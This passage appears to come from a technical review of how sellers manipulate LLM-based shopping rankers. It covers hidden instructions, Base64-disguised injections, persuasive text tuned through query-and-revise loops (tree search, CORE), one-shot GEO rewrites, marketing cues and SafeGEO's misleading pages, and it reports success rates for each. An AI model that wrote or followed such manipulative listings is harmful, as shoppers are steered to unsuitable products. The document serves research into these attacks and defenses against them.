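Sonnet 5 hardly changed its recommendations in response to instructions, even after repeated revisions. Haiku 4.5 did change its recommendations, although hidden instructions had failed on it in every search-agent trial, so a model that resists them in such trials may still be vulnerable to a more persistent attacker. Claims in the same place were far more effective on both models, bringing the target to first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for instructions. The claims did not have to be true, and an instruction filter would have no reason to remove them. The sample is small, covering two requests and two models from the same company.

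Instructions did no better in less visible places. In link titles and image descriptions, the gain was 0.292 on Haiku and zero on Sonnet. Disguising the instructions in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, raised the gain on Haiku to 0.750, but that figure comes from four trials. The disguise did not help on Sonnet. Sonnet sometimes described the planted text as embedded instructions and identified the page it came from, and a platform could pass that warning on to the shopper. Neither model consistently recognized the claims as manipulation.

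## Persuasive text tuned by querying the model

Some claims swayed Claude Sonnet 5 when instructions did not. A language model had usually revised these claims after seeing how they ranked. A seller can revise any product text this way and needs only the ability to query the ranker.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a seller wants to promote a blender. The seller gives a language model the blender's listing, the shopper's request and often the rival listings, and asks for a paragraph that will raise the blender's rank. The seller adds the paragraph to the listing and runs the ranker on all the listings. The seller then shows the writing model its paragraph and the resulting rank, and asks for a better one. The seller keeps the best versions and repeats this process until the blender ranks first or the budget runs out.

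If *a* is the added text, the loop is looking for

a* = the text *a* with the best average rank over *m* runs of the ranker

Averaging matters because a ranker can give different answers to the same prompt, but each run costs money, so *m* is usually small.

GCG also tries changes and keeps the best, but it swaps single tokens and needs the model's gradients. Here the writing model changes whole sentences, guided by the rank and by whatever it learned about persuasion in training, so the result usually reads like prose. A copywriter who writes a description once gets no such feedback on which sentences helped.

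### Tree search on real product pages

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test on real products in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. They collected 1,147 pages from manufacturers' websites in 50 product categories and used eight brands per category in their experiments. In each category, they tried to promote the product that ranked lowest on average.

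Their method adapts an algorithm for getting past models' safety training. It grows a tree of drafts instead of revising a single one. The writing model receives a draft's history, including earlier attempts and their scores, and writes several new versions. The program tests each version on two answers from the ranker, keeps the best few and branches again from those. A product scores 8 points if the answer names it first, 7 if second, and so on down to 0 if the answer leaves it out. The search stops once a version averages more than 7.

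| Model | Points gained (roughly places) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

The GPT-4 Turbo result is surprising because that model's rankings otherwise depended heavily on a product's brand and model name and hardly at all on its page. Pfrommer and colleagues found this by having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to describe a rival product instead, which let them test every brand with every page. A better-written page might therefore not have helped a tablet from the little-known brand CHUWI, but text tuned by the tree search moved it from the bottom half of the list to a consistent first place.

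However, the search allowed the writing model to produce text other than sales copy. The researchers call the resulting texts prompt injections and suggest they worked because models respond to apparent instructions anywhere in the prompt. The gains therefore measure how well the search works, but not how much of the effect came from persuasion.

Sonar Large Online, in the last row, is a Perplexity model that reads web pages. The researchers tested it only with text tuned on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They repeated the text 15 times throughout each target page, hosted the pages on their own server, and gave Sonar the links. The text achieved a little over half of the possible gain. But Sonar did not have to find the pages, and the researchers have only individual examples for Perplexity's full search product.

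### CORE's arguments and reviews

*Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates with text that looks much more like something a shopper might read. Its method, CORE, has three variants. The *reasoning* variant adds a step-by-step comparison that concludes in the target's favor. The *review* variant uses the prompt described earlier, which asks a model to write as if it had bought the product. Both use a feedback loop: an optimizing model receives the current draft, the ranking it produced and the ranking the seller wants, and revises the draft if the two rankings differ too much. The *string* variant, which has no such loop, is a 20-token sequence optimized on Llama-3.1-8B as a stand-in for the commercial model.

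The test set, ProductBench, covers 15 Amazon categories with 200 products each. For every product, the researchers took the top ten results from Amazon's search and made the last one the target. They gave the lists to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. With the best strategy, the target reached the top five in 91.4% of cases, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%.

These are the first-place rates for home and kitchen products:

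| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| Reasoning | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Review | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

The reviews are probably the most useful variant for a seller, because people rarely suspected manipulation. Human judges thought 18.4% of the listings with reviews had been manipulated, compared with 12.0% of unaltered listings, 62.1% of those with reasoning and 98.5% of those with strings.

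Jin and colleagues also tested the tree search on the same products, and it reached first place only 29.5% to 34.5% of the time. The comparison favored CORE, because its loop could query the target model, while the researchers generated the tree search's text with Llama-3.1-8B and then passed it to the commercial models. Which model writes the text seems to matter less. When the researchers swapped either the model that wrote CORE's first draft or the one that revised it for another of the four models, the first-place rate fell by at most 8.5 percentage points.

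All four models can search the web, but the prompt supplied the ten products and told the model to use only that information. The target was always last in the prompt, so the results don't show how much the text would help a product in the middle. Jin and colleagues report a success rate of exactly 0% without added text, but they also say they used the original ranking as the baseline. The target is last in that ranking by design, so the 0% may not measure what the models would have done without the text.

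List order still mattered after the tuning. In another test, three products near the top of the list each carried one variant. The variant that came first in the prompt usually won, but when the string came first, the review won.

### A second run with a smaller model

*SCI-Defense*, which shares three authors with CORE, reran the published CORE loop on 480 Amazon queries and 96 web queries, with GPT-4o-mini as writer, optimizer and ranker. Without added text, the target ranked in the top three for 16.5% of queries. Reasoning text raised this to 47.0% and review text to 66.7%. The target ranked first for 32.8% of queries with reasoning text and 55.6% with review text. These effects are large, but well below the rates CORE reported, which were 86.6% for the top three and 80.3% for first place.

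The web queries do not explain the shortfall. They raised the totals, because the target was already in the top three for 63.5% of them. On Amazon, where the baseline was 7.1%, 437 of 960 added texts (46%) moved the target from a lower rank into the top three. A smaller budget is not an obvious explanation either, because the second run's limit of five iterations came from CORE's own code. The original headline figures use the best strategy, which raises them slightly, but reasoning and review text were only a few points apart in the original home and kitchen results.

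The model is therefore the most likely cause. GPT-4o-mini is smaller than the models in the original test, and it may write weaker arguments or respond less to them when ranking. The second run changed the model in both roles at once, so it can't separate these explanations. Having GPT-4o write for GPT-4o-mini, and vice versa, would help settle the question.

In one example from this run, the query was for a PCV valve hose, a car part that carries gases out of the engine's crankcase, and the target was a hose from the brand Gates. After three iterations, the listing included a long first-person account by a supposed buyer, who explains what a good hose has to do and claims to have tried many brands. The buyer names several rivals that kink, wear out or fail in the heat, and says the Gates hose does none of this. The buyer then recommends some shops, argues that the hose is worth its higher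 price, and urges the reader not to hesitate. The hose moved from tenth place to first.

No one had tested any hoses. The text is addressed to a shopper throughout and contains no instructions for the ranker, so an instruction filter would miss it, but its argumentative structure makes it detectable in other ways.

#### Feedback or length?

The same study tested text that GPT-4o-mini wrote in one attempt. Nine kinds of rewriting put the target in the top three for 7% to 9% of Amazon queries, barely above the baseline. Six kinds of short text added to the listing did so in 3% to 12% of cases, still far below CORE's 46%.

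The texts also differed in length. Listings with CORE text had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest listings, while the six short texts were meant to be 120 to 220 words. When the researchers cut the CORE listings to the length of honest ones, the share in the top three fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. Cutting also removed much of the argument that the loop had tuned, so the drop may not be due to length alone. A typical CORE listing would still fit within OpenAI's recommended limit of 5,000 characters for a description.

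### SIREN's repeated attempts on one page

SIREN shows more clearly what repeated attempts add, because it records when each success occurred. Caville and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza in particular cities. To promote a chosen business, they then edited one of the pages each model had found. In seven of the eight combinations of request and model, the original recommendations did not include that business.

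Each trial used only one of 23 techniques, such as adding an answer to a list of frequently asked questions or putting a ranking claim in the page's metadata. Sonnet 5 wrote the edits and read the resulting recommendations to report the business's rank. Every attempt started from the original page, so edits did not accumulate. The researchers ran all 23 techniques on the restaurant and tour requests, then tried the eight most successful on the other two requests, for a total of 124 trials.

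The business reached first place on the first attempt in 12 of 124 trials (9.7%). By the fifth attempt the number had risen to 40, and by the twentieth to 62, or half. When the researchers ran the unedited pages 160 times, the business never came first, so chance variation in the rankings can't explain the successes. The rise doesn't prove that the feedback helped, because twenty independent drafts would also beat one, and the study did not test that alternative.

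A loop that stops at its first success will sometimes stop on a lucky answer. Caville and colleagues checked for this by running each of the 62 winning edits ten more times in fresh sessions, and the business came first in 80.5% of them. The difference between the models was large:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that reached first place | 39 of 62 | 23 of 62 |
| First place when repeated | 93.6% | 58.3% |
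| Both steps combined | 59% | 22% |

The last row multiplies the first two and is the best estimate of how often a seller who tuned an edit this way would rank first when a new shopper asked. It is lower than the headline figure of one half, especially for Sonnet, which dropped the business from its ranking in 26% of the repeated runs. The two models found different pages, so the table is not a strict comparison between them. Success ranged from 26% to 100% of trials across the eight combinations, and the trials within each combination shared the same pages and business, so the evidence is weaker than 124 independent trials would provide.

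Six of the eight pages that SIREN edited were independent blogs or guides, which the business would not normally control. The other two, both for wildlife tours, belonged to the business. But any seller who can pay for the queries can tune a copy of their own page in the same way and publish only the final version. That version still has to get through the live search system, a step that SIREN did not test.

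## Ordinary rewriting of product descriptions

Most sellers will rewrite a description once, or have a chatbot do it, using general advice about writing for language models, and will never tune the text through a feedback loop. A one-time rewrite contains no instructions to the model and need not contain anything false. The evidence that it works is much weaker than the evidence for tuned text, and the best-known figure supporting it does not measure ranking.

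### A 40% gain in words

The term generative engine optimization comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which tested nine kinds of rewriting on web pages. A language model made each page sound more authoritative, for example, or read more smoothly, or include statistics, quotations or references. The test used 1,000 queries, about a tenth of which concerned a purchase or other transaction. (The query set shares the name GEO-BENCH with the 2026 benchmark but is unrelated to it.) For each query, the researchers took the top five Google results, rewrote one at random, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer that cited its sources. They then measured how much of the answer drew on the rewritten page:

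share of a page = words in the sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer

When a sentence cites several pages, the measure divides its words equally among them. A second version gives more weight to sentences near the start of the answer. By this version, an unedited page had a share of 19.3%, close to an equal share among five sources. Adding quotations raised the share to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the paper's "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, smoother prose to 24.7%, and an authoritative tone to only 21.3%. Stuffing the page with words from the query, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. On Perplexity's live service, quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

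A product can take up a larger share of an answer without moving up in rank. Suppose a 200-word answer recommends five blenders, with 40 words on each, and ours is third. We add quotations to its page, and the model now writes 56 words about it and 36 about each of the others. Our blender's share has risen from 20% to 28%, a relative gain of 40%, but it is still third. The extra words might help sell it to a shopper who reads the whole answer, but they wouldn't help if a software agent bought the first product listed.

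The study's results suggest that something like this happened. With quotations, the plain share of words rose 43%, from 19.5% to 27.8%. The version that favors early sentences rose 41%, but it should have risen faster than the plain share if the model had also cited the page earlier. Puerto and colleagues likewise read these results as a sign that the edits don't generally get a page cited earlier. Comparing averages gives only weak evidence for that, but they also tested it directly.

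### Tests that measured rank

C-SEO Bench, their benchmark, has more than 1,900 queries in six domains. Three involve recommending products (Amazon goods, video games and books), and three involve answering questions from web pages, news articles and debates. GPT-4o-mini rewrote one document per query, using most of the original study's methods and two new ones. One new method combines seven kinds of rewriting. The other, called LLM guidance, adds a structured summary above the original text, which stays unchanged. The researchers then measured how many places the document gained in the answer.

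Of 54 combinations of method and domain, only three produced a statistically significant gain on GPT-4o-mini. (The results table lists ten methods instead of nine, which would make 60 combinations.) The summary worked for Amazon goods and video games, and the combined rewrite worked for Amazon goods. No method worked for answering questions, and none worked anywhere on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the average numbers of places gained for Amazon goods:

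| Change | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Summary at the top | +0.36 | −0.32 |
| Combined rewrite | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Authoritative tone | +0.11 | −0.53 |
| Quotations | +0.06 | −0.50 |
| Statistics | −0.07 | −0.82 |
| No rewriting, best place in the prompt | +2.77 | +1.61 |

Every rewrite of an Amazon listing lowered the average rank on Haiku. The significance analysis tested only for gains, so it doesn't show whether these losses are more than chance, but sellers would have little reason to pay for such rewrites.

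An average change near zero can include large rises and falls. The summary left 61.0% of the Amazon products unchanged in position, raised 26.2% and lowered 12.8%. The model named only five of the ten products, so it probably left out some of the unchanged ones both times. A seller who could check the result and undo a bad rewrite would do better than the average, but checking requires querying the model.

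The last row of the table gives the effect of list order. Puerto and colleagues moved an unedited listing to each position in the prompt and compared its rank with its rank in the original position. On GPT-4o-mini, moving a listing to first position raised its rank by 2.77 places on average, second by 1.78 and third by 0.67. Fourth position had almost no effect, and tenth lowered its rank by 0.78. Moving a listing to first position therefore raised its rank over seven times as much as the best rewrite did. Sellers can't choose their position, but conventional search optimization can improve it if the platform passes listings to the model in the order its search system returns them, rather than shuffling them.

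The nine one-shot rewrites in *SCI-Defense* used the original study's methods and left the top-three rate on Amazon at 7% to 9%. The best method, simpler language, raised the rate only from 7.1% to 8.7%, or about eight more queries out of 480. Depending on the method, the target's rank improved in 11% to 16% of queries. Every target started last in the list, so lack of room to rise can't explain the result. *SCI-Defense* notes that the methods were designed to increase a source's presence within an answer, not to rank it first.

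### E-GEO's search for a better prompt

GPT-4o-mini may simply be bad at writing product descriptions for this purpose. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) compared it with six other models and found larger effects, some good and some bad. The latest version of the dataset has 13,746 shopping requests adapted from a Reddit forum about durable products. The requests average 59 words, so they give the ranker far more detail than a phrase like "white leather chair". One is for a phone case that can survive a lumber yard. Each request comes with ten Amazon listings.

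The researchers used 2,000 requests for testing and rewrote one random listing for each, without showing the writer the request. Five models then ranked the lists: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the simplest test, the writer received one sentence asking it to optimize the description so that a language model would rank it higher. These are the average gains in places across the five rankers:

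| Writer | Average gain | Lowest and highest gain on any ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.57 | −0.20 to +1.12 |
| GPT-5 | +0.56 | +0.13 to +0.87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.36 | +0.15 to +0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.26 | −0.26 to +1.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.16 | −0.09 to +0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.03 | −0.27 to +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.36 | −0.49 to −0.07 |

The largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, and the best writers achieved about an eighth of that. The effect is modest, but rewriting costs almost nothing, and GPT-5's rewrites helped on every ranker.

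#### Specific advice mostly made things worse

Bagga and colleagues next wrote fifteen more specific prompts, each based on a common piece of advice, and gave them to GPT-4.1. Only four did better than the plain sentence. These were the prompts for text formatted like a chatbot's answer (+0.14 places on average), a list of frequently asked questions (+0.05), an emphasis on the product's advantages (+0.03), and headings and bullets (+0.02). Prompts for an authoritative tone (−0.64), a one-sentence description (−1.49), and advertising copy (−1.82) did worse. The prompt for a short story in place of a description lost more than four places, but the researchers included it because they expected it to fail. The ranking prompt also included an instruction to mark down manipulative listings, which may explain part of the drop for advertising copy.

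#### How the optimizer worked

The researchers then had a program improve the fifteen prompts. In each round, GPT-4.1 rewrote 100 listings using the current prompt, and four models ranked the results. A second copy of GPT-4.1 received all the prompts tried so far, with their scores on each ranker, and proposed a new prompt meant to raise the score on the worst ranker without lowering it on the best. The researchers replaced the rankers' names with letters so that the model could not favor its own family. After 20 rounds, the program kept the prompt with the highest average score on 500 separate listings. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no part in the search, so their rankings test whether the prompts work on other models.

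Optimization improved 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranker. Much of the improvement only reversed losses, as the average over all 75 rose from a loss of 0.75 places to a gain of 0.02. The best optimized prompt, which started as a request for rare vocabulary, gained 0.29 places on average. GPT-5 and Claude gained twice as much as writers with a one-sentence prompt, so choosing a better writer helped more than choosing a better prompt. With GPT-5 as the ranker, no optimized prompt gained more than 0.11 places. Nobody tested the optimized prompts with the stronger writers, so the two improvements might add up.

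The optimized prompts resembled one another much more than the original fifteen did. The researchers scored all of them by hand for ten features and found a common strategy. The typical optimized prompt includes instructions to summarize the product briefly, use labeled sections and bullets, give concrete uses, answer likely questions, include the words shoppers would search for without keyword stuffing, and keep to the facts.

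Rewriting a listing can help it match a request that the writer has never seen. In one example, the shopper in the dataset wanted insoles for working in a hospital. The original listing for a pair of Dr. Scholl's insoles advertises comfort "all day and all night". The new version says they suit nurses and other people who stand all day, and answers the question of which insoles are best for standing all day.

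The agreement among the fifteen prompts is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4.1 wrote all the revisions, and they may partly reflect how that model tends to write product descriptions. The researchers did not remove the features one at a time to see which ones mattered. Length and bullet points explain little of the gain, since longer descriptions did not gain more and bulleted ones gained only slightly more, if at all.

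The rewrites mostly kept to the facts. Three volunteers compared 100 of them with the originals and rated their faithfulness 91 out of 100 on average. They deducted points mostly for ordinary sales language, such as calling a flip-flop comfortable and stylish when the listing had described only its materials.

### Rewrites on live pages

All of these experiments put the text straight into a prompt. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published theirs as web pages and asked current assistants to read them. They invented 80 brands and made six versions of each brand's product with the same specifications and nearly the same price. One version had the original text, and the others had text from five optimization methods. The assistants received links to all six pages and ranked them. Claude received the same text directly, without the web. The table gives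 average ranks, where 1 is best and 6 is worst:

| Version | ChatGPT (GPT-6) | Gemini 3.6 | Grok | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.28 | 4.88 | 5.84 | 1.85 |
| Combined rewrite from C-SEO Bench | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.00 | 3.04 |
| Statistics added | 3.18 | 3.83 | 3.31 | 4.74 |
| E-GEO rewrite | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.01 | 1.91 |
| Tuned with CORE | 1.74 | 2.01 | 2.21 | 5.56 |

On the three live assistants, every rewrite beat the original on average. On Claude, the original came first, just ahead of the E-GEO rewrite, and the text tuned with CORE came last. A rewrite like E-GEO's is a good choice for a seller who doesn't know which model will read the listing, because it ranked ahead of or close to the other one-shot rewrites on all four models.

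The design makes wording matter more than it would in a shop. The six products differed almost only in their text, while real blenders also differ in power, price and ratings. The researchers also rewrote the seven customer reviews on each page, which an honest seller can't do. The gains are therefore probably close to the upper limit for ordinary rewriting.

Order still matters on these newer systems. When Kong and colleagues put the CORE version first in the list of links, ChatGPT ranked it first for 93.8% of brands, compared with 73.8% when it was last. Gemini's results are harder to explain. It ranked the CORE version first for 82.5% of brands when the order was random, but for only 28.8% when that version was listed first and 23.8% when it was listed last. A preference for certain positions can't alone explain this gap, because even if Gemini always ranked the CORE version first from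 the four middle positions, the average would be below 82.5%. The order of the other five versions may also have mattered, or Gemini may have changed between runs.

An automated check in the experiment found that all 80 descriptions with added statistics contained numbers the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The prompt for this method allows hypothetical data, and a writer who has only a product description has no source of real data. The same check flagged two of the 80 E-GEO rewrites and none of the combined ones. The method of adding quotations also produced invented expert quotes when *SCI-Defense* applied it to Amazon listings. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how genuine test results or quotations would affect a listing.

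### Social proof, discounts, scarcity and exclusivity

A seller can also add a familiar marketing cue and leave most of the description unchanged. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such cues on six models, using fictitious coffee machines, cameras and books from earlier experiments. The request was deliberately open, from a shopper who was looking for a coffee machine and wanted suggestions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the cue to one description and paraphrased the other nine so that the target's style would not stand out. The researchers shuffled the products and repeated each test 100 times.

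The table shows how the cues changed the share of answers that recommended a coffee machine, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over only the machines with a statistically significant change, and the number of those machines, out of ten, is in brackets.

| Cue | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
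| Social proof | +14.7 (3) | +18.8 (8) | +20.3 (3) | +10.6 (5) | +9.8 (4) | none |
| Discount | +9.5 (6) | +23.0 (9) | +19.0 (2) | +12.7 (6) | +37.4 (5) | +10.0 (2) |
| Scarcity | −19.0 (5) | −17.2 (6) | −22.0 (6) | −13.5 (6) | none | −15.0 (1) |
| Exclusivity | −28.3 (6) | −26.2 (9) | −27.8 (9) | −23.9 (7) | −30.1 (9) | −23.7 (10) |
| Expert authority | +15.0 (2) | −15.0 (1) | +5.3 (3) | none | −20.0 (1) | +14.5 (2) |

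Leaving out products whose recommendation rate did not change significantly makes the effects look larger than they were for a typical product. With the largest Llama model, for example, social proof made no clear difference for seven out of ten machines.

**Social proof**, such as a claim that many people have bought the product, helped on every model. Mistral did not recommend coffee machines with such claims significantly more often, but it ranked five of them about one place higher. For cameras, the recommendation rate rose on all six models. A blunt sentence from marketing experts, "This is the most popular choice among customers!", worked better still, raising the rate by 22 to 42 points, depending on the model, for six to ten products. The researchers estimate that social proof makes up for a rating about 0.27 stars lower.

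**Discounts** also raised the recommendation rate on every model, for both coffee machines and cameras. Advertising a discount, usually of about a quarter, without changing the price helped more products than halving the price without mentioning the cut. The shopper had not mentioned a budget, so the models had little reason to look for a low price, but the word "discount" evidently still counted in a product's favor. A seller with a real sale can advertise it honestly, but the model cannot tell from the listing whether a discount is real.

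Claims that only a few items were left (**scarcity**) made most models recommend coffee machines less often, by 13.5 to 22 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not recommend them significantly less often, but it ranked three of them about one place lower. The results for cameras were similar.

**Exclusivity** was the most harmful of the four cues. Presenting a product as meant for a select group lowered the recommendation rate on all six models, by 46 points in one case, for cameras. One sentence in *Bias Beware* lists scarcity and exclusivity among the cues that help, but its results show that both hurt. Marketers use scarcity to create urgency and exclusivity to create a sense of privilege. A model answering a general request may instead interpret them literally, as signs that the product could soon be unavailable or isn't meant for this shopper, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

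The other cues, including expert authority and storytelling, helped on some models and hurt on others. Larger models were not consistently harder to sway. Even when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned before answering, social proof still raised the recommendation rate for five products, and exclusivity still lowered it for seven.

The effects were weaker on real Amazon listings, and fewer products showed any clear change than in the fictitious sets. Social proof raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rates for three laptops from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%. Exclusivity lowered the average rate of the laptops it affected from 71% to 56%. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that real descriptions are longer, about 900 characters for dog chew toys compared with 220 for the invented coffee machines, and that many already contain sales language. For example, one original laptop listing included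 a claim that its processor beat a rival chip and an offer of a free USB card.

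## False and selective claims that promote unsuitable products

Most of the experiments so far measured how much a product rose in the ranking, not whether it suited the shopper. If two blenders are equally good, a description that moves one above the other does the shopper no harm. To measure harm, researchers must identify the products that fail the shopper's requirements and count how often a model recommends them.

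### Deciding which products are unsuitable

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six product types: meeting transcription software, baby monitors, carry-on backpacks, air purifiers, noise-canceling headphones and office chairs. In one request, a young software company wants a transcription tool. The company's hard requirements are a security certification called SOC 2 Type II, single sign-on (logging in with a company account) on the cheapest paid plan, and a policy against training AI models on customers' audio. Its preferences are a low price and good integration with Zoom.

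ChatGPT's shopping research feature found about 20 products for each request, along with web pages a careful buyer might consult. GPT-5.5 then extracted the requirements and preferences from each request and checked every product against the pages. The models under test never saw these labels. In the reference ranking, products that meet every hard requirement come first, and the order within each group depends on a score:

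U = α × (share of hard requirements met) + (1 − α) × (weighted fit with preferences) − λ × (penalties)

Here α and λ are fixed weights, and the penalties cover problems such as conflicting evidence and safety concerns.

For each request, the researchers randomly chose three targets that were not among the best products. Of the 1,800 targets, 1,754 (97.4%) failed at least one hard requirement, and the rest met them all but were worse choices than the best products.

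The model under test received the request, the candidates under invented names, and 22 documents. It had to rank the candidates and cite the lines it relied on. In each attack, one seller's page about one target contained misleading text, and the other documents stayed truthful. The prompt already provided some protection by instructing the model to take must-have requirements seriously, not to rely on vague marketing language, and to ignore instructions inside the documents.

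As a control, GPT-5.5 also wrote a truthful page about each target, using the same ten-line template as the misleading pages but stating the product's limitation. The documents totaled about 3,900 words in both conditions and differed by 20 words on average, so length can't explain the results.

### The seven building blocks

Wen and colleagues used seven kinds of manipulation in their misleading pages. The examples below come from a page for CanopyMeet Pilot, a transcription tool that lacks single sign-on on its cheapest plan. Each percentage is how often a target entered the top three when its page used only that kind of manipulation. Gemma 4 31B is an open model from Google, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a larger open model from China.

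| Building block | Example | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (truthful control) | The page states that the required plan lacks single sign-on | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Unsupported fit | A checklist marks single sign-on as included | 44.8% | 56.8% |
| Omitted caveat | The page leaves out the limitation | 68.9% | 67.8% |
| Irrelevant praise | The page stresses awards and rapid adoption | 42.2% | 42.9% |
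| Borrowed authority | The seller's page calls itself an independent buyer guide | 47.3% | 54.4% |
| Padded evidence | "Benchmark-style notes" praise the tool without testing the requirement | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Prominence | The page opens with a "quick answer" naming the tool as a leading match | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| Instructions to the model | The page tells AI assistants to rank the tool first | 19.2% | 42.4% |

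On both models, omitting the limitation worked better than lying about it. The researchers also tested a pair of more realistic pages, both with padded evidence and prominence, that differ mainly in whether they falsely claim that the product meets the requirement or omit the limitation. The page with the omission did better on all four models in the study, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Unlike an omission, a false claim conflicts with the truthful documents, which may lead the model to discount it.

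Instructions were the least effective method on both models, which is consistent with the tests on recent search agents. In this experiment, the prompt also told the models to ignore such instructions.

### How often unsuitable products won

The main results are averages over eight realistic pages, such as a buyer guide, a comparison note and an FAQ. Each page combines two or more of the building blocks. The second pair of columns shows how often the first-ranked product failed a hard requirement, whether or not it was the target.

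| Model | Target in top three, control | Target in top three, misleading page | First product fails a requirement, control | First product fails a requirement, misleading page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

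Three random picks from 20 products would include a given target 15% of the time. With truthful pages, all four models included the targets less often than that. When one page among the 22 documents was misleading, they usually included the target and put an unsuitable product first.

How much this harms shoppers depends on how they use the answer. The top three still contained at least one of the best products in 67.9% of Gemma's answers, down slightly from 71.2% with the truthful page. DeepSeek's share fell further, from 67.7% to 57.7%. A shopper who compares all three products could therefore often still find a good one, but a shopper or software agent that buys the first would usually get something that fails a requirement.

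The product type also mattered. On Gemma, misleading pages got 95.1% of office chairs into the top three but only 48.5% of backpacks.

### How the misleading page changes the answer

In one example, the shopper wanted headphones with at least 30 hours of battery life. When the page for the target headphones was truthful, Gemma ranked them 15th and noted that their battery life was too short. When the page was written to look like an independent buyer guide, Gemma ranked the same headphones first, called them a "leading match" and did not mention their battery life. It still cited battery life of more than 30 hours as a reason to buy the other two products it recommended.

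Wen and colleagues measured how common this pattern was by comparing Gemma's answers to the truthful and misleading versions. They traced three steps in which the model cites the misleading text, misses the defect, and then promotes the product. When Gemma's citations shifted toward the misleading text, it missed the defect in 54.1% of answers, compared with 6.7% when they didn't. When it missed the defect, the product entered the top three 92.8% of the time.

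But the target also entered the top three in 58.6% of answers where Gemma still recognized the defect. The full three-step sequence accounts for only about half (49.7%) of the promotions. DeepSeek often cited the evidence against the target and promoted it anyway, so it seems to have more trouble weighing the evidence than finding it. Even a correct warning may not help. In another example, Gemma identified a page as seller-controlled but still used it to rank an over-budget office chair first.

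These are correlations between parts of the same answer. A model's citations may not reflect what determined its ranking, and the researchers did not alter one step to see whether the next changed.

### Deception or emphasis?

SafeGEO's truthful control is more modest than most real product pages. The template describes the target as one plausible option among several and advises the buyer to compare it with others. The comparison therefore changes the page's enthusiasm as well as its honesty, and SafeGEO has no control page that promotes the product enthusiastically while clearly stating its limitation.

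The page that uses only prominence comes closest to testing emphasis without false claims. Its template allows changes to the title, the opening and some formatting but leaves the line about the product's limitation unchanged. This page still got the target into the top three 62.5% of the time on Gemma and 70.9% on DeepSeek. All eight realistic pages also use prominence, and on DeepSeek they average 72.6%, only 1.7 points higher than prominence alone. Much of the measured effect may therefore come from emphasis rather than false claims. The shopper ends up with an unsuitable product either way, so a rule against false statements would prevent only part of the harm.

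The exact wording also affects the results. The target reached Gemma's top three 20.6% of the time with one page that combined prominence with instructions, and 76.3% with a more natural page built from the same two blocks. Rewriting the examples could easily change the ranking of the seven blocks.

GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading pages and most of the labels, so two people independently checked a sample of 60 requests. They agreed with GPT-5.5 on every hard requirement. They agreed with it 78.8% and 75.2% of the time on whether a product met a requirement, about as often as they agreed with each other (76.7%). Most disagreements arose where the evidence was inconclusive, so the documents may not show whether some "unsuitable" targets were in fact unsuitable. This makes the amount of harm less certain, but it doesn't undermine the rise in the top-three rate, because the targets were the same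 in both conditions.

Three of the four models are mid-sized, with 24 to 31 billion parameters, and the researchers ran DeepSeek with its reasoning turned off. They tested none of the leading commercial models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash resisted every attack in the search-agent trials described earlier, but in SafeGEO the target was already on the list of candidates, and the model couldn't look for more evidence.

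The order and number of documents also mattered. On DeepSeek, the top-three rate was 75.9% when the misleading page came first and 58.4% when it came last. The rate rose to 99.3% with five documents instead of 22, probably in part because the model had less information about the other products.

### Popularity claims when products are close

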